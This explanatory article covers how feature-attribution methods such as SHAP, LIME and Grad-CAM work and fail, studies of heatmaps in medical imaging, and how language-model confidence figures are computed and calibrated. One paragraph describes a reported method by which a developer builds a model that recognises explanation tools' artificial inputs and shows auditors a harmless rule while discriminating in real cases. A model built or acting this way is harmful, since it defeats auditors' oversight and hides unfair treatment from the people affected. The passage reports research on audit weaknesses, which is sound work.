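SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain it with a company that wants to share out its profit. For each employee, the company compares the profit with and without that person, for every possible group of colleagues who might be at work, and takes a weighted average. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied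 the rule to a model's inputs:

φ_i = Σ over sets S that exclude i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

In the simplest version, v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the other inputs have reference values. The factorials give the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For a linear model, the score of input i is its weight × (value − reference value).

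For the refused loan applicant, we can use as the reference the lender's average applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 8, 5 years in the job and a z of 0.4.

- Income: 0.08 × (30 − 40) = −0.8
- Debt: −0.10 × (12 − 8) = −0.4
- Years in job: 0.20 × (2 − 5) = −0.6

These sum to −1.8, which is the gap between the average applicant's 0.4 and this applicant's −1.4.

Averaging over orderings matters when the software explains the probability p, which is not linear in the inputs. If the software changes income first, from 40 to 30, p falls from 0.599 to 0.401. If it changes income last, after debt and years, p falls from 0.354 to 0.198. Income's score is the average change over all six orderings, −0.18.

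A SHAP score measures how much one input contributes to the gap between this output and the reference output, averaged over every order of switching the inputs. Like LIME, the general method needs only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. Three inputs give 8 combinations and 20 give more than a million, so in practice the software runs a sample of them or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

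Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three desirable properties. The scores add up to the output, missing inputs get zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. The proof applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means, including what it means for an input to be absent, so it does not show that SHAP is the one correct answer.

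### The reference is part of the explanation

The same applicant and the same formula give very different scores with other references:

| Reference (income, debt, years) | Reference z | Income | Debt | Years in job | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all (0, 0, 0) | −3.0 | +2.4 | −1.2 | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Average applicant (40, 8, 5) | +0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| Applicant who only just passes (35, 8, 5) | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

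The first row repeats the earlier answer to "why", in which income was the applicant's strongest point. In the other two rows, income is the biggest problem when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, and the short time in the job is the biggest problem when the comparison is with someone who only just qualifies. All three rows are correct, but each score depends on the comparison used, so a screen that shows "income −0.8" is incomplete without "compared with our average applicant".

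A reference of zero is especially risky, because what zero stands for can be an arbitrary choice made when coding the data. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model that uses a person's gender. For a man, gender gets a score of 0 if men are coded as 0, but −10 in an equivalent model if men are coded as 1.

Many SHAP tools avoid choosing a single reference by averaging over many people in the data. When inputs are correlated, both common ways of filling in absent values have drawbacks. Taking the values from people chosen at random creates unlikely combinations, such as a very heavy person with a low body mass index. The other approach takes them from people who resemble the person whose prediction is being explained in the inputs that are present, but it can give credit to inputs the model never uses. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that did not take body mass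 index as an input. The second approach still gave body mass index a high score, because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. They recommend the first approach for finding out what a model computes, and the second for finding out what information it relies on, for example to check whether it has picked up a protected characteristic through other inputs.

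For text, there is no obvious reference. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers that represent each word with zeros, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, mention a paraphrase of the sentence as another option. Large language models write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a separate output to explain. Each new token also depends on the ones before it, so a full attribution for a 300-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt has about 345,000 scores. Someone has to decide which tokens to explain and how to group the scores. If the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, much of the credit for the answer may go to that reasoning rather than to the user's prompt.

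### Testing the maps with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, either in one layer at a time or in progressively more layers starting from the output, and draws the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if its map looks the same as before, the map can't be showing what the trained network learned. The second test compares the original network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels.

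According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, the maps from some methods did not depend on the model's weights or training data. These methods included guided backpropagation, a variant of the input gradient that produces crisp outlines by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those outlines by a Grad-CAM map. They produced some of the most attractive maps available, so a map's looks are not a reliable guide to whether it describes the model.

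Later work complicated this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, but that the outcome depended partly on how those weights were drawn. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the choice of images also matters. When a picture contains a single object, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both outline it, because there is little else to outline. The researchers therefore made images with more than one object and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the sanity check in this setting.

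Failing the original test is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but doesn't prove that it always ignores the network. Passing is a minimum requirement that rules out maps that would look the same for any network. A map can still change completely when the weights change and misrepresent what each set of weights does.

### Deletion tests and disagreement

Another way to test a map without people is to delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how far the output moves. Baer and colleagues note that the results depend on how the software deletes an input, and that different versions of the test can contradict each other. In the lending model, "deleting" income by setting it to the average raises z from −1.4 to −0.6, while setting it to zero lowers z to −3.8. Sundararajan and colleagues also point out that an image with holes in it is unlike anything in the network's training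 data, so the network's output may drop for that reason alone.

Instead of deleting inputs, researchers can make artificial data in which they know which inputs determine the right answer, then check whether the map highlights them. But Baer and colleagues point out that a network can be accurate on such data without using the inputs its designers intended, so a map that highlights other inputs may be correct.

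The methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. The chest X-ray study measured how much of each map fell on the chest. For a network whose Grad-CAM maps had passed the random-weights test, this measure correlated only weakly between LIME and either Grad-CAM or SHAP.

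The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is 0 for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, since it is the smaller one at every step of the path. SHAP gives each input half, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that preferring one result over the other is "somewhat subjective". The danger is that a display labels both results "importance", and that someone defending a model can pick whichever looks better. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that anyone who publishes an attribution also states the assumptions behind it.

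The same method can give different scores if a developer retrains the model. Suppose an application form asks for both monthly and yearly income. One training run may put most of the weight on monthly income and another on yearly income, though the two models are equally accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs overlap like this, no ranking can be true to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and put every pair of inputs in order. Averaging the scores over many trained models makes them more stable but leaves overlapping inputs tied.

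A developer can also deliberately make these methods produce misleading explanations. In 2020, Slack and colleagues showed this for LIME and SHAP, which both run the model on artificial inputs. These inputs often look different from real ones, so software can be trained to recognise them. The researchers built systems that discriminated in real cases but applied a harmless rule to inputs that looked artificial. The explanations then mostly described the harmless rule. An auditor who can only query a model and read its LIME or SHAP scores therefore can't rely on them to reveal what a developer wants to hide.

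### What the impossibility theorem excludes and allows

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large class of methods, inferring what to change from a feature's score can fail badly. People often make this inference, for example when they take a score of −0.8 for income to mean that more income would help.

Suppose two models' outputs depend only on income, the reference income is 40, and the applicant earns 30. Both models output 0.2 at 30 and 0.6 at 40, so a method that satisfies completeness must give income the same score, −0.4, in each. The first model's output rises steadily from 30 to 40, while the second's falls from 0.3 at 28 to 0.1 at 32 and then climbs to 0.6 at 40. A small raise would therefore help the applicant under the first model but hurt them under the second, a difference the score doesn't show.

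The theorem generalises this example. It concerns what a user can infer, from an input's score alone, about how the output responds when that input changes within some range around its present value. It has three conditions:

- The method is complete and also "linear", which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.
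- The reference lies at least partly outside the range in question.
- The model belongs to a family flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside the range and to bend freely outside it. Neural networks of moderate size qualify.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the score, such as "a negative score means that more would help", is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling whether a model's output rises or falls with the input. The rule's lowest chance of being right among models whose output rises and its lowest chance among models whose output falls add up to at most 1, which a coin toss already achieves. The same limit applies to telling whether the model responds to the input at all, so a score of zero does not show that a model ignores, say, a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

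SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the requirements in the theorem, so Sarpong and Commey overstate the result when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The −0.4 in the example is still a correct statement of the gap from the reference, which is what SHAP measures. But the theorem rules out any guarantee that the score can also be used to answer a question about nearby changes.

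The theorem does not rule out every use of feature scores. If the model is linear, as the lender's z is, the scores and the reference together show how each input acts. The plain gradient reliably shows the effect of a small enough change, although that change may be too small to be useful. Methods such as LIME that lack the two properties the theorem assumes fall outside it, but that doesn't make them reliable. And because the theorem concerns the worst case, trained networks might behave better in practice.

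Bilodeau and colleagues tested this last possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They asked whether the scores predicted the effect of raising or lowering an input, and whether the network responded to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tables, the gradient and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was about as good as guessing. The image results are limited evidence against heatmaps, because the test changed one pixel at a time, whereas people look at regions. The table results are harder to dismiss, because a refused applicant does want to know what happens if one entry changes.

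Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on an exact question and then running the model enough times to answer it. The loan applicant's question about clearing the debt needs only one run, but other questions need many more. In one of the researchers' examples, the question is whether a model responds to any of ten pixels that carry a watermark. If the model's output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

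## Can a viewer tell from a heatmap that a decision is wrong?

Heatmaps seem well suited to hospitals, since a doctor can compare the coloured area with the patient's X-ray. Chapagai and colleagues write that showing a heatmap assumes the reader will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of the image.

Viewers can tell from a heatmap that a decision is wrong only if the maps for wrong decisions look different from the maps for right ones, and if they notice the difference and interpret it correctly. Neither is guaranteed. As with the fox's ears in the earlier example, a harmless shadow that a network mistakes for a tumour can light up just as a real tumour would. A network can also rely on a hospital's label in the corner of the image and still be right about the patient.

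### Do wrong decisions have different maps?

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. One was a convolutional network and the other a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. The researchers tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network scored each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and flagged a finding if its score exceeded a threshold. This came to 303,768 decisions per network. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and hospital.

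Instead of asking people to judge the maps, the researchers calculated how strongly each one concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = (share of the map's total that lies on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest fills)

If the chest fills 60% of the image and contains 90% of the map's total, the enrichment is 1.5. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1.

If misplaced maps exposed errors, correct flags would tend to have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The first two columns of figures below give the chance that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. "Confidence" here is the distance between the network's score and its threshold. The last column shows the effect of adding enrichment to an error detector that the researchers had fitted at the NIH. The detector already used confidence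 and whether the network produced similar outputs for an X-ray and its mirror image.

| Convolutional network | Enrichment alone | Confidence alone | Change from adding enrichment to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, enrichment scored between 0.522 and 0.536, and adding it to the detector raised the detector's score by at most 0.005. Even allowing for statistical uncertainty, the gain was no more than 0.011 for either network at any of the three sites.

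Heatmaps for wrong flags were usually as well centred on the chest as those for correct flags. For the convolutional network, median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both.

A stricter check is whether the brightest point of the map falls on the disease itself. Radiologists had outlined 520 findings on the Stanford X-rays. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline for 57.5% of them with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists, asked to mark the most representative point, marked one inside the outline 88.8% of the time. Even when the convolutional network had correctly flagged a finding, the brightest point fell outside the outline about 31% of the time, so a doctor who rejected every flag with a misplaced bright point would reject nearly a third of the correct ones.

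### Why the pattern reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong than others with the same confidence. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct. The detector fitted at the NIH had learned to treat concentration as a sign of error, so in Hanoi it did worse than a detector that didn't use the maps. LIME and SHAP maps changed in the same direction, so the reversal is unlikely to be specific to Grad-CAM.

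Much of the reversal probably came from the mix of findings at each hospital. Suppose maps for enlarged hearts are always concentrated and maps for thickened lung linings are always diffuse. At one hospital, 70% of the heart flags and 60% of the lining flags are wrong. At another, the figures are 40% and 60%. Concentration would then go with errors at the first hospital and with correct flags at the second, even though it can't help a viewer pick out which *heart* flags are wrong. The real data fit this explanation fairly well, since enrichment was close to useless within single findings at both the NIH and Hanoi. The labels also differed, because five radiologists agreed on Hanoi's, while the NIH's came from software that searched written reports. Some of the NIH's "wrong" flags were therefore probably real findings missing from the labels.

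Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each hospital did not make the maps useful for spotting wrong flags, but it helped somewhat with missed findings, raising the result by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four comparisons outside the NIH. Missed findings often had concentrated evidence that fell just short of the threshold, but a doctor won't see this if the screen shows heatmaps only for flagged findings. Chapagai and colleagues think the labelled cases would be better used to adjust the thresholds. With the NIH threshold, the convolutional network caught 42.4% of oedema cases at the NIH and 0.8% at Stanford.

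The results are strong evidence against using enrichment as an automatic check for wrong flags. But no radiologist used the maps in this study, and one might see problems that enrichment misses. Enrichment measures whether the map is on the chest, while a radiologist might notice that a map for an enlarged heart peaks at the top of a lung.

### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with heatmaps in which the fault was visible. Their randomised study, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without AI, they got three with predictions from a reasonably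 accurate model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps.

One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and are irrelevant to the diagnosis. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

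Clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased model reduced their accuracy to 61.7% without heatmaps and 63.9% with them. This 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points of harm to 7.2 points of benefit. The heatmaps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI. Heatmaps also made little difference with the accurate model, with which clinicians were right 75.9% of the time without heatmaps and 77.4% with them.

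A heatmap that highlights the collarbones gives only a clue to the fault. To recognise the fault, a clinician had to work out that the model was in effect estimating the patient's age, and had to know that models sometimes do such things. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Better training might therefore improve these results, although a busy doctor would still have to draw the right inference from the heatmap for each patient.

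### Good advice with a bad-looking map

People can also notice that a heatmap looks wrong and wrongly reject the decision. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a lesion that the system correctly identified as malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region. Seven kept their original diagnosis of benign, and one, a senior reader, changed to malignant. The researchers chose this single case because it was controversial, so it can't show how often this happens. The misplaced peaks in the chest X-ray study suggest that there would be many opportunities for this mistake.

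An unconvincing map can also come from an accurate model. *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that accurately classified scans for a muscle disease, but an evaluation with seven radiologists found that its maps lacked anatomical precision and were of limited clinical use. A doctor can't tell from an odd-looking map whether the model is unreliable, the model has found a real sign in an unexpected place, or the mapping method is poor.

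In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 people, of whom 15% were medical students and the rest physicians. Participants judged one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis for each of eight kinds of explanation, which included heatmaps, boxes drawn around the suspected disease, written reports, chatbot conversations and combinations of these. Across all eight kinds, 50% of participants trusted false diagnoses, and heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses.

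Participants rated a diagnosis with a heatmap 2.73 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 3.24 for a diagnosis with no explanation. They also thought heatmaps slowed them down. A box combined with a written report got the best ratings, but still led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Each format had only one incorrect case, so the ranking of formats by errors may just reflect which cases were hard. The low ratings for heatmaps are more informative, though ratings don't measure whether a format helps people catch mistakes.

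Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also had a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

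### How much can people learn from a correct heatmap?

Doctors have years of training, so it is hard to tell what they learn from a heatmap and what they already knew. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem with a task in which prior knowledge was no help. They showed 200 people wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. Every line contained random ups and downs plus one added peak (class A) or valley (class B). A heatmap highlighted the part of the line that supposedly determined the AI's choice, but people had to work out for themselves that peaks meant A and valleys meant B.

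The researchers made up the data and the decisions instead of using an actual AI, so they knew exactly what a correct heatmap should highlight. Each participant saw heatmaps of only one quality level. In the 85% condition, for instance, the researchers shifted the highlighted region sideways so that 85% of it covered the deciding feature and 15% covered an irrelevant stretch next to it. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the decisions for 20 more without feedback.

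| Heatmap correctness | Average share of predictions correct (chance is 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others did little better than guessing. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 75% right. Performance therefore gets worse somewhere between 100% and 70% heatmap correctness, but we can't tell from this experiment exactly where, because the difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance.

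People who saw poor heatmaps often didn't realise how little they had learned. At 55% correctness, 37% still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the heatmap when asked what pattern the AI used, for example by saying that it focused on "the hot areas". They apparently hadn't considered what those areas contained.

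The simulated AI was always right, so this experiment measured whether people could predict its decisions, not whether they could catch wrong ones. But someone who can't tell what a model normally does with the highlighted region will struggle to notice when it does something odd. The task was also easier than most real ones in that every decision depended on a single feature in a single place.

### Looking for an unknown shortcut

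A model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a quirk of its training data, as the newsgroup classifier did with message headers. Heatmaps are thought to be good at finding shortcuts, partly because LIME famously showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether heatmaps also reveal shortcuts that nobody knows about in advance.

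The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then trained networks on the data. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if this switched its answer to the class trained with the shortcut more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the rate was below 10% for every class and shortcut.

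The faulty network's maps highlighted the tag on hand X-rays that contained it. Their similarity to an ideal map, which would mark only the tag, was between 0.65 and 0.81 depending on the method, where 1 is identical and anything above 0.75 counts as high. But the sound network's maps for the same images scored between 0.46 and 0.61, even though that network didn't rely on the tag, so a viewer could easily conclude that a sound model was using a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a map to highlight.

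The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told some participants about possible shortcuts. Among those not told, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with heatmaps, so the heatmaps made people a little more cautious but didn't lead them to reject it. Among those told, the median rating with heatmaps was 3 for both faulty and sound models.

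Only one group rejected a faulty model, with a median rating of 2. Its members had been told about shortcuts and saw a different kind of explanation, which scores named concepts by how much they affect the output. A score next to the shortcut's name needs much less interpretation than a bright patch on a heatmap, but someone has to think of the concept before the software can test it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a more optimistic view, arguing that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. Like related research, it compares explanations from faulty and sound models, which is a fair way to test whether the maps contain any signal. But a doctor or loan officer usually has only one model and so can't make that comparison.

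### Where heatmaps have helped

Heatmaps do much better when someone already suspects a particular artefact and has images that contain it. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) trains a network on images in which a white square in the corner always means "automobile". On test images with the square, the input-gradient map peaked on it 96% of the time and the Grad-CAM map 100% of the time. The textbook warns that such tools can reveal a shortcut only "if you know to check". An auditor who wonders whether an X-ray model relies on hospital tags can collect tagged images and check whether the heatmaps peak on the tags.

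A heatmap is harder to interpret when the artefact is missing from the image. In the textbook's example, Grad-CAM still peaked in the empty corner of 92% of the images without a square, which might puzzle a viewer who had never heard of the square. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports a case without even that clue. A network had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch in its training images, and it misclassified a test image that had no patch. Grad-CAM could not reveal the cause because the patch was not in the image it was explaining. The researchers found the cause by tracing the decision back to regions of the training images.

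Pooling the heatmaps from many images can reveal a shortcut even if no one suspected it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that inspecting individual heatmaps can uncover a bad strategy but can never show that a model consistently avoids one. It describes a method that clusters heatmaps by similarity. Each cluster should correspond to one way the model reaches its decisions, so a person can look at a few examples from each instead of thousands of maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) divides every image into segments and lists each segment's average importance in one table. This method detected shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of the images.

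A similar approach works for sound. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) planted five misleading sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. Software that looked for recurring themes in the explanations clearly identified three of the four. For the fourth, wind, it reported only a "continuous sound". It reported no shortcuts in classifiers that had not learned one.

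These successes involve faults in a model that recur across many decisions, and a developer has time to investigate them. A doctor with one patient has a single map and little time, and the model's mistake may not come from a shortcut. Learning that a model relies on a hospital tag is a good reason to retrain it, but the model may still be right about this patient.

For a single decision, a highlighted region may be more useful as a pointer to evidence the doctor can check in the original image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) studied this with chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs, and found that explanations people could check helped them inspect the image. Of the 24 AI recommendations, 6 were wrong, but every participant got the wrong advice on the same X-rays, so the study can't fully separate the effect of bad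 advice from that of difficult images.

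## Where does a displayed confidence figure come from, and how do people read it?

A confidence figure estimates how likely a model's answer is to be right, but it doesn't show which parts of the input led to that answer. People can use it to decide which answers to check, and it can work better for this than a heatmap. On the chest X-rays, the networks' confidence separated right flags from wrong ones better than their heatmaps did. But an "80%" on a screen can come from several different calculations, and people can't tell which from the number alone.

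### Where the number comes from

The lender's 0.80 comes from a classifier's output probability. A classifier that chooses among many outcomes computes a score for each one and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The interface usually shows the largest probability.

A language model also computes probabilities, but for tokens, not for whole answers. If the question is multiple-choice, software can read the probabilities that the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as its next token, and rescale them to add up to 1. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used this method. An open question is harder, because the right answer can take many wordings and each has its own probability. For open questions they gave the model its own answer back, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability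 of "true". Both methods need access to token probabilities, which companies selling access to their models often withhold, as Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*

Software can also calculate a confidence figure from how often repeated answers agree, which requires no such access. It asks the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and groups the answers by meaning. If eight answers say Canberra and two say Sydney, the figure for Canberra is 80%. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

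A developer who can read the model's activations can train a probe on them. A probe is a small separate model that uses questions with known answers to learn which activation patterns go with right answers and which with wrong ones.

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the language model for a percentage, which it generates like any other text. The model can also express doubt in words such as "probably", but these are hard to convert into numbers. Tao and colleagues point out that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%.

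### Calibration and ranking

To measure calibration, researchers put answers with similar stated confidence into groups and compare each group's average confidence with the share that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the size of the group:

calibration error = Σ over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose a system states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, of which 75 are right, and 60% in each of another 100, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 points, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 10 points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight and would make the error in this example 11.2 points. Scale Labs reports this version for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions.

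Someone deciding which answers to check also needs the figures to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the score from the chest X-ray comparison. It is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher figure, counting ties as half. Random figures would score 0.5 on average. The system in the example has 130 right answers and 70 wrong ones, so there are 9,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 3,375 pairs and the same figure in 4,350, so the AUROC is 0.61.

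A system can be well calibrated and still rank its answers poorly. If the developer relabels every 90% as 75% and every 60% as 55%, the calibration error falls to zero but the AUROC stays at 0.61. If the system instead states 65% for all 200 answers, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but the figure doesn't help users choose which answers to check.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, compared several sources of confidence on trivia questions, using Gemma 3 4B, a small language model that got 57% of them right:

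| Source of the figure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Percentage stated in words | 0.554 |
| Token probabilities (how widely the model spread them at the first token) | 0.701 |
| Probe on the last layer's activations | 0.805 |
| Ten repeated answers | 0.999 |

The model stated near-maximum confidence in almost 98% of its answers, although its activations contained much better information about which ones were right. The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because Cacioli counted how many of the ten answers were correct, which requires an answer key. A real interface could count only how many agreed.

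Cacioli then trained the model to state percentages based on those counts. The planned version failed because it left out questions the model usually got wrong, and so gave the model almost no examples of low confidence. A second attempt included those questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The retrained model nearly always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so the figures are useful for ranking answers but are about 17 points off at both ends. The retrained model also answered fewer of the trivia questions correctly.

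The best source of a confidence estimate differs from model to model. On short factual questions, Tao and colleagues found that GPT-5's stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.72, while Claude Sonnet 4's were no better than chance, at 0.49. When the models were told to use cautious wording if unsure, Claude Sonnet 4's wording alone had an AUROC of 0.82, while GPT-5's had only 0.53.

### Correcting the figure

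Temperature scaling, a common way to improve calibration, divides the model's scores by a constant called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. Developers choose the temperature that makes the probabilities best fit a set of cases with known outcomes. With a temperature of 2, the refused loan applicant's z changes from −1.4 to −0.7 and the confidence in refusal falls from 0.80 to 0.67. Every other applicant's z is halved too, so the ranking stays the same and the lender's officer is no better at picking out the doubtful refusals. The correction may also stop working if the lender starts receiving a different kind of applicant.

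A prediction set replaces the single answer with a list that should contain the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. In a simple version, a developer takes cases with known answers, looks up the probability the model gave to each right answer, and finds a cutoff that 90% of those probabilities reach. For a new case, the software lists every answer whose probability reaches the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.20 and the model gives one patient a 0.55 probability of pneumonia, 0.35 of heart failure and 0.10 of chronic lung disease. The doctor sees "pneumonia or heart failure". A longer list indicates a more doubtful case. But the 90% is an average over all patients, so the lists could miss a rare disease in most of the patients who have it.

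### How well calibrated are the models of 2026?

Some recent models are fairly well calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a task of filling gaps in proofs. When GPT-5.2 was most confident, its error was less than one point. Gemini 3 was the second most accurate model on this task, yet its calibration error was 27 points, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration.

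Users also can't assume that a newer model will be better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and GPT-5 scored 0.117. The recent but smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. In every family tested, larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation.

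The same figure can also mean different things from different models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on reading values from pictures of charts and reasoning about them. Average stated confidence was about 98% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, but its average stated confidence was only 89%. A person who learned to trust a figure of 98% from GPT-5.6 Sol would place too much trust in the same figure from Gemini.

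Confidence was much further from accuracy when a model had to predict its own success at research. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, all of which it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving, and state a probability for each before trying. They excluded 13 that were already solved or did not pose the intended question clearly. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs:

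| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 0 |

The model's own figures implied that it should have solved about 54 problems. It repeatedly mistook a plausible way of simplifying a problem for a full proof. But the figures ranked the problems better than chance (AUROC 0.71), so a mathematician deciding what to attempt first would probably have benefited from their order while being badly misled by their size. The ranking result rests on only nine successes, and several of those came from applying the same argument to related problems. The figures were also forecasts, and a model might be more accurate when judging an answer it has already written.

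### Confidence compared with a feature explanation

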